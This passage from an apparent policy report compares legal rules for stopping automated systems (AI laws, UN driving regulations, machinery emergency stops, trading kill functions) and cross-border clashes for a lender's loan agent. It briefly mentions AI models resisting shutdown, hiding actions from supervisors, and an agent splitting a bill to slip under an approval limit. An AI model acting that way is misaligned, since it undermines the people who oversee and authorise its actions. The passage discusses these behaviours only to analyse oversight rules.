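| California, Senate Bill 53 | Must report critical incidents it discovers | Not covered | None | In force |
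| California, Senate Bill 1047 | Covered for copies it controls | Not covered | None | Vetoed in 2024 |
| H.R. 9917 | Doubtful | Not covered | None on the narrow reading | Proposal, lapses on 3 January 2027 |
| California's November 2026 report | Depends on the statute | Depends on the statute | Depends on the statute | Recommendation |
| UK amendment NC12 | Not addressed | Covered if its servers count as a data centre and the agent has enough users or serves essential services | Could be shut down | Not adopted; government opposed |

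NC12 comes closest because it focuses on the machines, regardless of who made the model. But it would cover the shipping company's agent only if the agent were available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers and operators of essential services. It probably wouldn't cover a planning tool that twenty employees use.

In this example, the company can shut down its own servers and has good reason to do so once it notices the problem. Notifying others is harder, because Senate Bill 53 requires the report from the developer, which may never learn of an incident on a customer's servers. The company knows about the incident but has no duty to tell the state. If thousands of firms had downloaded the same faulty model, each might treat the problem as a local malfunction.

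## Takeover and stop rules for vehicles, machinery and trading systems

Laws on stopping dangerous machines are much older than laws on AI. Perez notes that the US Congress required interstate railways to fit continuous brakes in 1893, so that the engineer could control the train's speed. Modern rules for cars, factory machinery and trading software are often much more exact than the AI Act, which requires a stop in a "safe state" but does not define the term. Some set how many seconds a person has to respond, what condition the machine must end in, and what must happen before it restarts.

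### When the car asks the driver to take over

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without further input from the driver. Like other UN vehicle regulations, it binds only the countries that apply it. The UN Treaty Collection's *United Nations Regulation No. 157* lists 57 parties. The regulation came into force in January 2021 and first limited these systems to 60 km/h, but an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h in January 2023.

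While the system is on, it does the driving, and the driver may be able to watch a film on the car's screen if national traffic law allows it. When the system can't continue, for instance because the lane markings have disappeared, it must issue a "transition demand", which asks the driver to take over. The film stops, and the car gives a visual signal together with a sound or vibration. If the driver doesn't respond, the car follows a set sequence:

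1. Within 4 seconds, it must intensify the warning and include a physical signal such as a vibration.
2. After 10 seconds at the earliest, it starts a minimal-risk manoeuvre, an automatic stop intended to reduce the danger to everyone on the road.
3. It switches on the hazard lights and slows to a standstill, normally braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared.
4. The system then switches off. The car won't move without manual input, and the driver can't reactivate the system until the next engine start.

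At 130 km/h, a car that held its speed for the full 10 seconds would travel about 360 metres before braking and another 160 metres before stopping. The 10 seconds is a minimum because a sudden stop on a motorway is also dangerous. After a severe failure, however, the car may begin the manoeuvre immediately. If the need for a handover can be foreseen, for example at an exit, the car must request it early enough to stop before that point even if the driver does not respond.

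The car must stop in the place that minimises risk in the circumstances. That may be the hard shoulder, or its own lane if it can't leave the lane safely. Systems that operate above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre.

The regulation also specifies how the car checks that someone is available to take over. The system must issue a transition demand if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unfastens the seat belt. Otherwise, it must have detected at least two signs of availability in the past 30 seconds, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement. If it hasn't, it warns the driver, and must issue a transition demand if the warning continues for 15 seconds. Article 14 of the AI Act has no comparable test of whether a supervisor is available.

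Drivers can override the system by steering or braking, but the car may reduce or suppress their input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. This unusual exception is hard to reconcile with the statement in the regulation's introduction that the driver can override the system "at any time". It is defensible for a driver who has just woken up and wrenches the wheel towards a lorry, but few people would want a general AI law to let systems overrule their supervisors.

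### When the driver is supposed to be driving

Most cars on sale with automated steering require the driver to keep watching the road. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), in the Official Journal of the European Union, covers driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. A driver who trusts the system may stop paying attention, and according to the regulation's introduction, this risk grows as the systems get better.

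The system must therefore monitor the driver's hands and eyes. Looking at the dashboard doesn't count as paying attention. A driver who looks back at the road for as little as a fifth of a second may count as attentive again, but the carmaker must have a way of dealing with drivers who keep glancing away. The regulation also acknowledges that the monitoring can't detect a driver who looks at the road while thinking about something else. The clerk who signs letters without reading them presents the same problem, except that the car can track where the driver is looking.

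Suppose a carmaker offers the same driver-assistance software in Germany, China and the United States. A driver travelling at 120 km/h on a motorway takes both hands off the wheel, looks at a phone and ignores every warning.

In Germany, Regulation 171 requires the car to ask an inattentive driver, within 5 seconds, to look at the road and hold the wheel. It must intensify the request to look at the road within another 3 seconds, and tell the driver to take direct control no more than 5 seconds after that. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car must begin a safe stop within 10 seconds of the first intensified warning. The stop must therefore begin within 18 seconds of the driver looking away, in which time a car at 120 km/h travels 600 metres. If the car can propose lane changes for the driver to confirm, it must also be able to move to a slower or emergency lane on a motorway when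 that is safe.

China's mandatory standard for combined driver-assistance systems, GB 47955-2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles* reports that 70 per cent of new passenger cars sold there in 2026 have these systems. The standard also covers user instructions and training, according to Caixin's *China Sets Safety Requirements for Assisted Driving* (2026).

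The official notes to the September 2025 draft show that it closely followed Regulation 171. The intervals between warnings were the same, but the draft counted the last 10 seconds from the instruction to take direct control, so the stop could begin as late as 23 seconds after the driver looked away. One example in the notes also allows counting from the earlier warning, which would give 18 seconds, as in Germany. At 120 km/h, a vehicle travels about 167 metres in those five seconds.

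The Chinese draft was stricter about blocking the system after a driver stopped paying attention. It required the car to block the system for a period after a single automatic stop caused by an inattentive driver, or after a certain number of lapses. Regulation 171 requires a block only after more than one such stop, though the block then lasts until the driver restarts the car. *China mandates safety rules for driver-assist systems as adoption hits 70%* (Li, 2026) describes the final Chinese rules as stricter overall than the international ones.

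The draft also let the system resume by itself after light braking, defined as slowing by no more than 30 km/h within two seconds. The reasoning was that drivers might hesitate to brake when they should if every touch of the brake switched the system off.

In the United States, no federal safety standard sets these times or requires the car to stop itself, so the carmaker decides how the car responds to the driver with the phone. Carmakers also certify their own vehicles against the federal standards, whereas European authorities must approve a vehicle type before anyone can sell it.

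| | Germany | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | UN Regulation 171 | GB 47955-2026 (figures from the 2025 draft) | No federal standard on driver attention |
| First warning | Within 5 seconds | Within 5 seconds | Carmaker decides |
| Start of automatic stop | Within 18 seconds | Within 23 seconds, or 18 on another reading | Carmaker decides whether to have one |
| Block on further use | Until restart, after more than one automatic stop | For a period, after one automatic stop | Carmaker decides |
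| Check before sale | Approval authority reviews documents and tests | Track tests, document checks and 72 hours of driving on each type of road | Carmaker certifies its own vehicle |
| Position in December 2026 | In force | Applies from 1 January 2027 | Regulator can act on safety defects |

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can still force a change if it finds a safety defect. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars after the agency concluded that its Autopilot system might not do enough to keep drivers attentive. Tesla disagreed with the analysis but sent out a software update that made the warnings more prominent and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly ignored them. In April 2024, after more crashes, the agency opened an investigation into whether the update had worked.

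The recall introduced warnings and a lockout much like those that Regulation 171 now requires, but only after years of use on public roads. But a defect investigation examines how ordinary drivers behave, which an approval test with a professional driver may not reveal.

### Cars with nobody to take over

Deadlines for alerting a driver to take over are of no use in a robotaxi, which has no driver. On 24 June 2026, governments meeting at a UN forum in Geneva adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. They voted twice because the countries belong to different treaties. Under the 1958 agreement, whose members include Germany and Japan, a vehicle approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. China and the United States belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes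 a UN official who expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027.

Even then, American law won't change automatically. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft by the law firm Sidley, each country in the 1998 agreement decides through its own procedures whether to adopt the text, and the United States almost certainly will not. China has written its own mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, for cars that drive themselves in some or most conditions. It also covers remote assistance and takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to TechNode.

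The global rules are less exact than Regulation 157. They require the manufacturer to provide a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, and they rely on audits and monitoring more than on pass marks. According to Sidley, the draft required that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision" but set no numerical performance limits.

The rules are also looser about the end state. A system that can't continue must reach a "mitigated risk condition". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance under which the vehicle should normally stop fully and have its parking brake on. It could stop in its lane, on the shoulder, after leaving the motorway or in the nearest parking space, depending on the situation and what the vehicle can do.

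This flexibility is sensible, because the same rules have to cover a motorway lorry and a city-centre taxi. But it also means two manufacturers could handle the same failure differently and both comply.

In the United States, the power to take driverless cars off the road belongs largely to the states. Since May 2026, Texas has required companies that operate them commercially to hold an authorisation from its Department of Motor Vehicles. The company must certify that its vehicles can reach a minimal-risk condition if the driving system fails. The department can suspend or restrict the authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public, which would stop a whole fleet without anyone having to reach each car. A car with a human at the wheel doesn't need the authorisation, even if the driver is using a phone.

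California used a similar power in 2023, when it suspended Cruise's robotaxi permits three weeks after an accident in San Francisco. Another car had hit a pedestrian and thrown her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which struck her and stopped. The robotaxi then classified the collision incorrectly and tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres. Pulling over usually reduces risk, but here it caused further injury.

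### Emergency stops on machinery

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027, more than eighteen months before the AI Act's high-risk duties begin for AI in regulated products. It replaces a 2006 directive that already required emergency stops on most machines.

The stop device must be easy to see and quick to reach, and must stop the dangerous process as fast as possible without creating new risks. It must work in every operating mode. Once someone presses it, the stop command stays in force until a person deliberately releases the device. Releasing it may allow a restart but must not cause one, so a conveyor belt won't start again by itself while a worker frees a colleague's caught sleeve.

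The emergency stop requirement exempts hand-held machines and machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the danger. An emergency stop button doesn't help, for example, if it stops a tool no faster than the normal stop button. The AI Act's "appropriate and proportionate" wording may permit similar exceptions, but it doesn't specify them.

For autonomous mobile machinery, such as a driverless forklift, the regulation also requires a supervisory function where relevant. The supervisor can stop or start the machine remotely, or move it to a safe position, but only while able to see its working area, directly or through cameras. The machine must also alert the supervisor to dangers that require intervention. It must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive, which avoids a common weakness of human oversight, where a machine keeps running with no one supervising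 it.

The United States has no single equivalent. Federal workplace rules require emergency stops on certain equipment. Industry standards cover many other machines, but they are voluntary unless a law or contract adopts them.

Even a well-designed stop button works only if someone presses it. Perez describes how a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a Massachusetts station in February 2026 and his shirt tightened around his throat. For more than twenty minutes, passengers went by without pressing the marked stop button beside him, and he died ten days later. Pressing the button required no permission or expertise, so passengers had both the means and the authority to stop the escalator.

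### Kill functions in financial trading

Trading rules are the closest existing model for software agents, because a trading algorithm places orders with real money much faster than a person can check them. Since January 2018, Article 12 of the EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has required investment firms that use such algorithms to have a "kill functionality". The firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue it is connected to. It must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order.

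Other articles require compliance staff either to have direct access to the function or to be in contact at all times with someone who does. Monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event, and the firm must be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading conditions.

The American counterpart, Rule 15c3-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), focuses on preventing bad orders. Brokers with market access must have automated controls that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear erroneous. The broker must keep these controls under its direct and exclusive control, with some exceptions, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule. The rule doesn't expressly require a kill function, though many American exchanges offer one. EU firms also need pre-trade controls.

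The first enforcement case under the SEC rule shows why both kinds of control matter. In late July 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on seven of its eight servers. On 1 August, outdated code on the eighth began sending large numbers of unintended orders. Staff tried to fix this by removing the new software from the other seven, which spread the fault to them. In about 45 minutes, Knight traded 397 million shares and lost more than $460 million. The SEC later fined it $12 million.

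A kill function would have limited the loss if someone had used it early, but it would not have reversed the trades already made. Cancelling orders would have helped little while the program kept sending new ones. Limits that blocked orders automatically would not have required anyone to diagnose the fault.

China puts more weight on knowing who is trading. Under securities rules in force since October 2024, programme traders must report information such as their accounts and software before they start. If a serious technical fault could disrupt the market, they must act at once, for example by pausing trading or cancelling orders. Under exchange rules that followed in July 2025, accounts that place or cancel at least 300 orders in a second or 20,000 in a day are supervised more closely, even if the trader has done nothing wrong.

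### Could rules for software agents be this exact?

Several of these provisions could apply to agents with little change. A version of Article 12 could require the furniture maker to be able to cancel any order its purchasing agent had placed that the supplier had not yet accepted, and to know which agent and which employee were responsible for each order. The rule that releasing an emergency stop must not restart the machine would fill a gap in the AI laws, none of which specifies who may restart a system. Agents could also be subject to response times, so that if the purchasing manager didn't answer a payment request within an hour, the agent could not make the payment.

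Vehicle testing methods would partly carry over to AI agents. Regulators could require firms to trigger the stop control during a simulated purchase and measure how long each connected service takes to halt, much as inspectors measure how a car responds to an absent driver. But testing one purchasing task would reveal little about an agent that also answers customers and edits contracts, whereas 72 hours on a motorway cover a good share of the situations a lane-keeping system will encounter.

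The main difficulty in applying similar stop rules to office agents is deciding what state the system should end in. Legislators could choose a standstill for cars in advance because a stopped car is usually safer than one whose driver has stopped responding. An office agent has no equivalent, because stopping halfway through a purchase may be worse than finishing it. The vehicle rules also became less exact as their scope widened from lane keeping on motorways to any kind of automated driving, and an agent's range of tasks is wider still.

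This suggests writing exact rules for particular actions, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, rather than for agents in general. Payments would be the easiest place to start because a bank can hold a transfer and cancel it on request, as an exchange can with an unexecuted order. Emails are harder because usually nobody can recall one after it arrives.

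## Where national duties clash

Exact rules for payments or messages would still bind only the firms they cover. A firm whose agent works in several countries must follow several sets of rules at once. Suppose a lender based in Frankfurt has subsidiaries in Seoul, Hanoi, Denver and Shanghai. All five offices use the same AI agent to decide on personal loans. The lender built the agent itself and runs it from one code base. The agent reads each application, checks income and debts, sets an interest rate and sends the answer.

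### When a law reaches a foreign firm

The EU AI Act applies to providers and deployers outside the Union if their system's output is used in the Union. It clearly applies if the Denver office screens applicants for Frankfurt. It is less clear whether it applies when a woman in Lyon asks the Denver office for a loan to buy a car she will keep in Colorado. The lender makes and carries out the decision in Denver, and only the decision letter reaches France. The Act's preamble refers to output "intended" for use in the Union, which favours the lender unless it is seeking European customers.

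Colorado's statute applies to anyone doing business in the state who uses automated tools in consequential decisions. It mainly protects Colorado residents, but it also protects any individual whose eligibility for an opportunity in Colorado is being evaluated. The woman in Lyon could therefore have rights under Colorado law even if the AI Act doesn't apply.

South Korea's AI act applies to conduct abroad that affects Korean users or the Korean market. A firm with no office there must appoint a domestic representative if it passes any of three thresholds: 1 trillion won in total annual revenue, 10 billion won in revenue from AI services, or an average of one million daily users in Korea. The lender would need a representative only if it closed its Seoul office and kept serving Koreans online. The ministry could then contact the representative, who may have no technical means of stopping the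 agent.

China's 2023 measures apply to generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China, wherever the provider is based, and the regulator can have a foreign service blocked for breaking them. The measures would probably cover an agent that chats with applicants, but might not cover one that only calculates a score and sends a fixed letter. China's Personal Information Protection Law would apply either way, because it covers foreign firms that process data to serve people in China. Vietnam's AI law also covers foreign organisations, and requires those that supply high-risk systems to have a contact point in the country.

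### One loan agent in five cities

The AI Act lists creditworthiness checks on individuals as high-risk. South Korea gives loan screening as an example of a decision that can make AI high-impact. The table assumes that both Korea and Vietnam would put this agent in their stricter category.

| | Frankfurt | Seoul | Hanoi | Denver | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be able to supervise it | Trained staff with authority | A person whom the firm names publicly | Staff of the provider and deployer | No continuous duty | No one under binding AI rules; guidelines leave final decisions to users |
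| Who must be able to reverse a decision | A human reviewer, if the applicant asks | The lender's staff, if the decision was fully automated and the applicant's objection is valid | Staff able to intervene | A trained reviewer, where commercially reasonable | Presumably a person, once the applicant refuses a solely automated decision |
| Who must be able to stop it | The supervisor; the lender must suspend use if it suspects a risk | Whoever receives an emergency request, but only for danger to life or body | The lender, after a serious incident | No one | The provider, if the agent generates illegal content |
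| Who may order it off | National authority, usually the financial supervisor for a bank | Science minister, after finding a breach | State authority | A court, if the attorney general sues | Internet regulator, for generative services |
| Who must be told | Applicants; the authority if there is a risk or serious incident | Customers, in advance | The authority, after a serious incident | Applicants, before use and within 30 days of a refusal | Applicants who ask for an explanation; the regulator, about illegal content |
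| From what date | Review in force; authority's powers since 2 August 2026; high-risk duties from 2 December 2027 | In force; AI act since 22 January 2026 | 1 March 2026, or September 2027 for agents already running then | 1 January 2027 | In force since 2021 for automated decisions and 2023 for generative services |

Suppose a software update makes the agent read weekly wages as monthly ones. An applicant in Frankfurt who earns €700 a week, or about €3,030 a month, appears to earn €700 a month and gets a refusal.

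In December 2026, the AI laws in these five places would rarely require the lender to switch the agent off for this fault. The EU's duty to suspend use doesn't apply yet, and the fault endangers nobody's life in Seoul. The Chinese rules might require the lender to give an applicant an explanation, but not to stop the agent. Vietnam's law would require action if the refusals amounted to a serious incident. Even after 1 January, the Denver office could keep refusing people who are paid weekly for up to 30 days before the first explanatory letter was due.

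### The same words for different duties

Laws that apply to the same agent can clash in four ways. In a contradiction, obeying one law means breaking another. In a mismatch, the same term stands for different duties. Duties accumulate when a firm can obey them all but must do the work several times. Spillover occurs when one state's order changes the service elsewhere.

Human review is central to both California's and Colorado's rules on automated lending decisions, but it applies at different stages. In California, a person's involvement in the original decision can take a tool outside the rules, while in Colorado review is mainly something the applicant may request afterwards. A lender that records "human review" for both states may be using the term for two different things.

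California's and Colorado's rules also cover different decisions. Zweifel-Keegan notes that California's concern the provision or denial of a service, while Colorado's extend to prices and other terms likely to materially limit someone's access. Suppose the agent offers a three-year loan of $10,000 at 15 per cent instead of 9, which adds about $1,030 in interest. California's rules may not apply, since the borrower got the loan, but Colorado's could if the higher rate effectively put it out of reach.

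The two states also differ in the data they cover and the notices they require. Colorado's act applies to several sets of data that California exempts (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). California requires businesses to give a detailed notice of how the tool works and how to opt out, no later than when they collect the data. Colorado requires only a prominent public notice at first, and the details after a refusal. A lender could put both notices on one web page, but can't use Colorado's in place of California's.

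### Duties that accumulate

Several laws apply to a single loan refusal in Frankfurt. Nannini and colleagues list the AI Act and the GDPR as laws that apply to financial agents that assess creditworthiness, and add the EU's investment rules if the agent also gives investment advice. The EU's revised consumer credit directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, gives borrowers a further right to human intervention when a lender assesses them automatically. One well-trained reviewer could probably satisfy the directive and the GDPR, though the lender would have to document compliance with each.

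Kyrychenko and colleagues warn that one AI decision can break several laws and draw several penalties. The maximum fine is 4 per cent of worldwide turnover for the most serious GDPR breaches and 3 per cent for most breaches of the AI Act's high-risk duties. Authorities setting a fine under the Act must consider any fines the firm has already paid for the same conduct under other EU or national laws, but the Act doesn't expressly require them to consider a penalty in Colorado or South Korea.

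Penalties can accumulate when several national authorities apply the same law to much the same conduct. Data protection authorities in Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, €20 million under the GDPR in 2022 over a database of faces collected from the internet, and the Dutch authority added €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview replied that it had no business in the EU and that the GDPR didn't apply to it, and an authority can fine a foreign firm long before it collects any money.

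Legislators can reduce the duplication. A lender that refuses credit in the United States must already give the applicant a notice under federal law, and Colorado accepts the same notice if it also contains what the state requires. Colorado's statute has no similar provision for notices under foreign law.

### One state's order, another state's service

One country's action can change an AI service in other countries. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. Before restoring access, OpenAI introduced a form that let users across Europe object to the use of their data for training. A national action can also restrict a service abroad, as when the US Commerce Department used an export law against two of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

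How much a stop order in one country would affect the lender's other offices depends more on the agent's servers than on its code. If the Hanoi office runs its own copy, an order from a Vietnamese authority can stop that copy alone. If all five offices share one copy in Frankfurt, engineers must be able to cut off Vietnamese requests separately, or the order will also stop loan decisions in Denver.

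Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute over whether strict European rules will spread beyond Europe. Christoph (2026) argues that they mostly won't, because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and change only the documents that come with it. By contrast, the GDPR made firms rebuild their data systems, and it was then cheaper to use the new systems everywhere. Iradukunda (2025) argues the opposite about the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, because the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself and making a separate model for each market would cost too much.

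The two arguments are compatible if they concern different duties. The lender can write a longer explanation for applicants in Frankfurt without changing anything in Seoul. But if the model must not hide its actions from supervisors, the developer will probably train it that way for users everywhere.

### Where obeying one law breaks another

The control duties themselves mostly add to one another, so the lender could generally meet them by following the strictest rule everywhere. None of the laws compared here forbids a firm from appointing a supervisor, offering a review or installing a stop button, and none of their stop rules requires an AI system to keep running. Banking law comes closest to such a requirement. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks to plan how critical services will continue during a failure, but a bank can meet this duty by keeping enough staff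 to decide loans by hand.

The claim fails for the records that supervisors and investigators need. In one American case, three Chinese banks refused to hand over records about a company suspected of working for North Korea. They argued that Chinese law required the request to go through the Chinese government. A federal judge held them in contempt and fined each bank $50,000 a day, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 2019. The banks could not obey both the American subpoenas and their own country's law. The case did not involve AI, but an AI loan agent's logs are also bank records, so the same conflict could arise over them.

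China has since written the restriction into two broader laws, which bar firms from giving foreign courts or law-enforcement bodies data stored in China without official approval. If the wage fault first appeared in Shanghai, Colorado's attorney general might demand the logs from there to find out when the lender learned of it. Unless the Chinese authorities approved the transfer in time, the parent company might have to choose which authority to disobey.

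Colorado's statute doesn't require firms to make disclosures to consumers that federal law prohibits, and it lets them withhold information that state or federal law protects, but it makes no such exception for foreign law. This gap could matter more if the final rules require as much detail as the October draft. Crenshaw objects that the draft would require lenders to name each source of personal data, including individual data brokers, and to list within 15 days every third party holding relevant data that the lender lacks. For an applicant who recently moved from Frankfurt or Shanghai, some of those parties would be abroad.

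### One team watching five offices

A central team in Frankfurt could notice the wage fault sooner than five separate teams could, because the same pattern would show up in every office. But supervisors who open individual loan files need personal data from abroad, and the rules for transferring it depend on which way it is sent.

In China, the requirements depend on how many people's data a firm sends abroad. Financial account details count as sensitive information. If the Shanghai office sends this information abroad for more than 10,000 people in a year, it normally needs a security assessment by the internet regulator. For fewer people, a standard contract or a certificate is usually enough. In Vietnam, a firm must file an impact assessment with the authorities within 60 days of first sending personal data abroad.

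Supervision in the other direction can be harder. The team might want colleagues in Shanghai to watch the system overnight, Frankfurt time. If those colleagues work for a separate company, even a subsidiary, European data protection authorities treat their viewing a file on an EU server as a data transfer. In May 2025, Ireland's data protection authority fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could view European users' data remotely and the company had not shown that the data had equivalent protection there. TikTok appealed. The decision doesn't ban all access from China, but it makes it risky to rely on staff in Shanghai to meet a European duty of supervision.

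The EU recognised South Korea's data protection as adequate in 2021, but the decision excludes credit information sent to firms under Korea's financial regulator, so the lender would probably need a separate contract for transfers to Seoul. The EU's arrangement with the United States covers only firms under certain federal regulators, which excludes most banks, though a non-bank lender in Denver could join.

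American law also limits access from China. A Justice Department rule, in force since April 2025, restricts arrangements that give staff in China access to financial data on more than 10,000 Americans. It exempts some financial services and routine administration within a corporate group. The lender's lawyers would have to decide whether checking a loan agent for faults falls under either exemption.

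The central team often doesn't need the files. If each office reported its refusal rates for weekly-paid and monthly-paid applicants, the fault would be visible without sending any names abroad. A local supervisor could then open the affected files. But the Frankfurt team can't reverse an individual refusal from a percentage, and a fault that affects three people may not show up in the rates. A firm that supervises this way therefore needs someone in each office with the authority to reverse refusals.

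### Keep, delete or hand over

When someone stops an agent, its logs become evidence, and several laws may apply to them at once. Colorado requires deployers to keep compliance records for at least three years after a decision. The AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months. But the GDPR requires firms to delete personal data once they no longer need it, and sometimes when the person it concerns asks.

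A copyright case against OpenAI shows how these duties can conflict. In May 2025, a federal judge in New York ordered the company to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, even when users asked for deletion or privacy laws required it. OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its privacy commitments. The duty to keep new logs ended that September.

The conflict was only partial, because the GDPR lets a firm refuse to delete data it needs for legal claims, and OpenAI was defending itself against one. But that exception covers only what is necessary for the claim, and a European regulator might think that keeping almost everyone's conversations was more than necessary. The lender could face the same dispute if a court in Denver ordered it to keep every loan file on a shared server, including files that people in Frankfurt had asked it to delete.

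A halt order can also require deletion. In 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete photographs from its facial-recognition system, along with any algorithms developed from them. If the FTC issued a similar order against the loan agent while a German authority was still examining the same model, deleting the model would destroy the German authority's evidence. Keeping a sealed copy would preserve the evidence but might violate the FTC's order. The practical answer is to ask one authority for a delay before deleting anything.

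### Washington against the states

The Denver office also faces a dispute within the United States over whether states may regulate AI. As of December 2026, no federal statute overrides state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws from a budget bill, and the executive branch has since led the effort to block them.

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the order told the attorney general to form a task force solely to contest states' AI laws in court. It also bars states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. The order puts pressure on states but can't override their statutes, because only the Constitution, an act of Congress, a treaty or a regulation that Congress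 has authorised can do that. EPIC's president, Alan Butler, made this argument in an op-ed four days after the signing.

The FTC tried another route in July 2026, when it asked for comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal law would displace a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. The theory, set out in the executive order, is that a state may require developers to alter truthful output, which could then deceive customers in breach of federal law. If that were right, a lender that adjusted scores to prevent discrimination would face state and federal duties that it could not both meet. But the law that the proposal singled out no longer existed, as Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. The theory fits Colorado's replacement statute poorly, because that statute requires notices, corrections and human review rather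 than adjusted scores. The FTC's statement was still a proposal in late November.

The courts haven't settled the matter either. In April 2026, the Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado's 2024 law, objecting to an exemption for algorithms designed to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported that the department had never intervened in a case against state AI regulation. On 27 April, the court suspended enforcement and gave xAI 28 days to renew its challenge after the state issued final rules or replaced the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

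Colorado replaced the law 17 days later, before any court had ruled on whether it was valid, so it is uncertain how much the suspension protects the lender. Staney reports that the suspension still holds back enforcement, but Gibson's (2026) summary of the order in *xAI v. Weiser* refers only to the 2024 act. Davis Polk (2026) notes that the new law takes effect on 1 January only if the attorney general finishes the rules by then. The rules were still not final in early December, but the Denver office would be unwise to plan on a delay.

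US Representatives Obernolte and Trahan have introduced their June draft as H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers in the areas of risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. States could still regulate deployers, so Colorado's right to human review of a loan refusal would probably survive. Emergency shutdown isn't one of the listed areas, although a developer could argue that California's proposal to verify shutdown procedures amounts to an audit. Like the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9925 lapses on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

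The next House will have a Democratic majority, and the bill's sponsors are already changing its approach. On 19 November, Trahan's office proposed "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. In September, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress for a comprehensive framework, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

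A floor would guarantee borrowers some protection in every state but do little to reduce mismatch between state laws, because states could still exceed it in different ways. Someone would also have to decide which laws are more protective. Colorado's law covers more lending decisions than California's, but California offers some borrowers a way to opt out before the agent decides, so neither law is plainly stronger.

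## How firms comply across borders

The lender with offices in Frankfurt, Seoul, Hanoi, Denver and Shanghai has to keep operating while Congress and the courts argue over which laws survive. It has five main options: build one agent that meets the strictest rule, run regional versions, keep the agent out of a market, shift duties to suppliers or customers by contract, or run one management system and map it to every law. Large firms usually combine several.

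### One product built to the strictest rule

To build a single product, the lender would adopt the strictest version of each requirement. Its agent would have the stop capability that the EU will require, South Korea's publicly named supervisor, and Colorado's human review, done without help from AI. Its engineers would have only one agent to test and repair.

In May 2018, Microsoft extended the main rights in the GDPR, such as seeing and deleting one's data, to consumers worldwide. By then it had about 1,600 engineers working on GDPR compliance. Once they had built the tools for Europeans, offering them to everyone else cost comparatively little.

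Microsoft proposes one company-wide rule on human control in its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026 for its own models. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Under such a code, the consultant's travel agent would leave the €600 hotel bill unpaid instead of splitting it into three payments below the approval limit.

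Most stop rules give someone the means or authority to stop a system, while Microsoft's draft addresses whether the model resists being stopped. This is useful in every country, since no legislature wants a model that resists shutdown. But Microsoft can amend the draft at any time, and a customer that runs another developer's model on Microsoft's cloud does not benefit from it. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but it intends a revised version to guide development from 2027.

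A firm can copy a software feature to all its offices with little extra work, but each additional human review takes staff time. Suppose each of the lender's offices refuses 1,000 loans a month, 8 per cent of those applicants ask for a review, and each review takes 20 minutes. Offering Colorado's review only in Denver takes about 27 hours a month, while offering it in all five offices takes about 133 hours, close to a full-time job. The actual increase is somewhat smaller, because applicants in Frankfurt, Seoul and Shanghai already have some right to human involvement.

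The strictest rule may also not last. In 2025, staff of California's privacy agency estimated that narrowing its draft rules on automated decisions would cut businesses' first-year costs from $834 million to $143 million. About 90 per cent of the businesses originally covered would no longer have to comply. A firm that had already built its product to the earlier draft would have paid to comply with a rule that never took effect.

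Sometimes no single rule is the strictest, as with California's opt-out and Colorado's later review, so the lender would have to offer both. A stricter product doesn't help when one country demands records that another forbids the lender to send.

### Regional versions

A firm can instead keep one code base and switch features on or off by country. Tesla did this in 2019, when it limited its driver-assistance software in Europe to meet a UN regulation on steering. Owners in Europe using Summon, which moves a parked car with nobody inside, had to stay within 6 metres of the car. Later that year, Tesla released a version in the United States that worked from up to 200 feet (about 61 metres) away.

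Separating data and staff can be very expensive, whereas changing a setting costs little. TikTok puts the cost of Project Clover, which holds European users' data under separate protection, at €12 billion over ten years. It is too early to judge whether the separation satisfies regulators. TikTok objected that its 2025 Irish fine concerned the years before the project.

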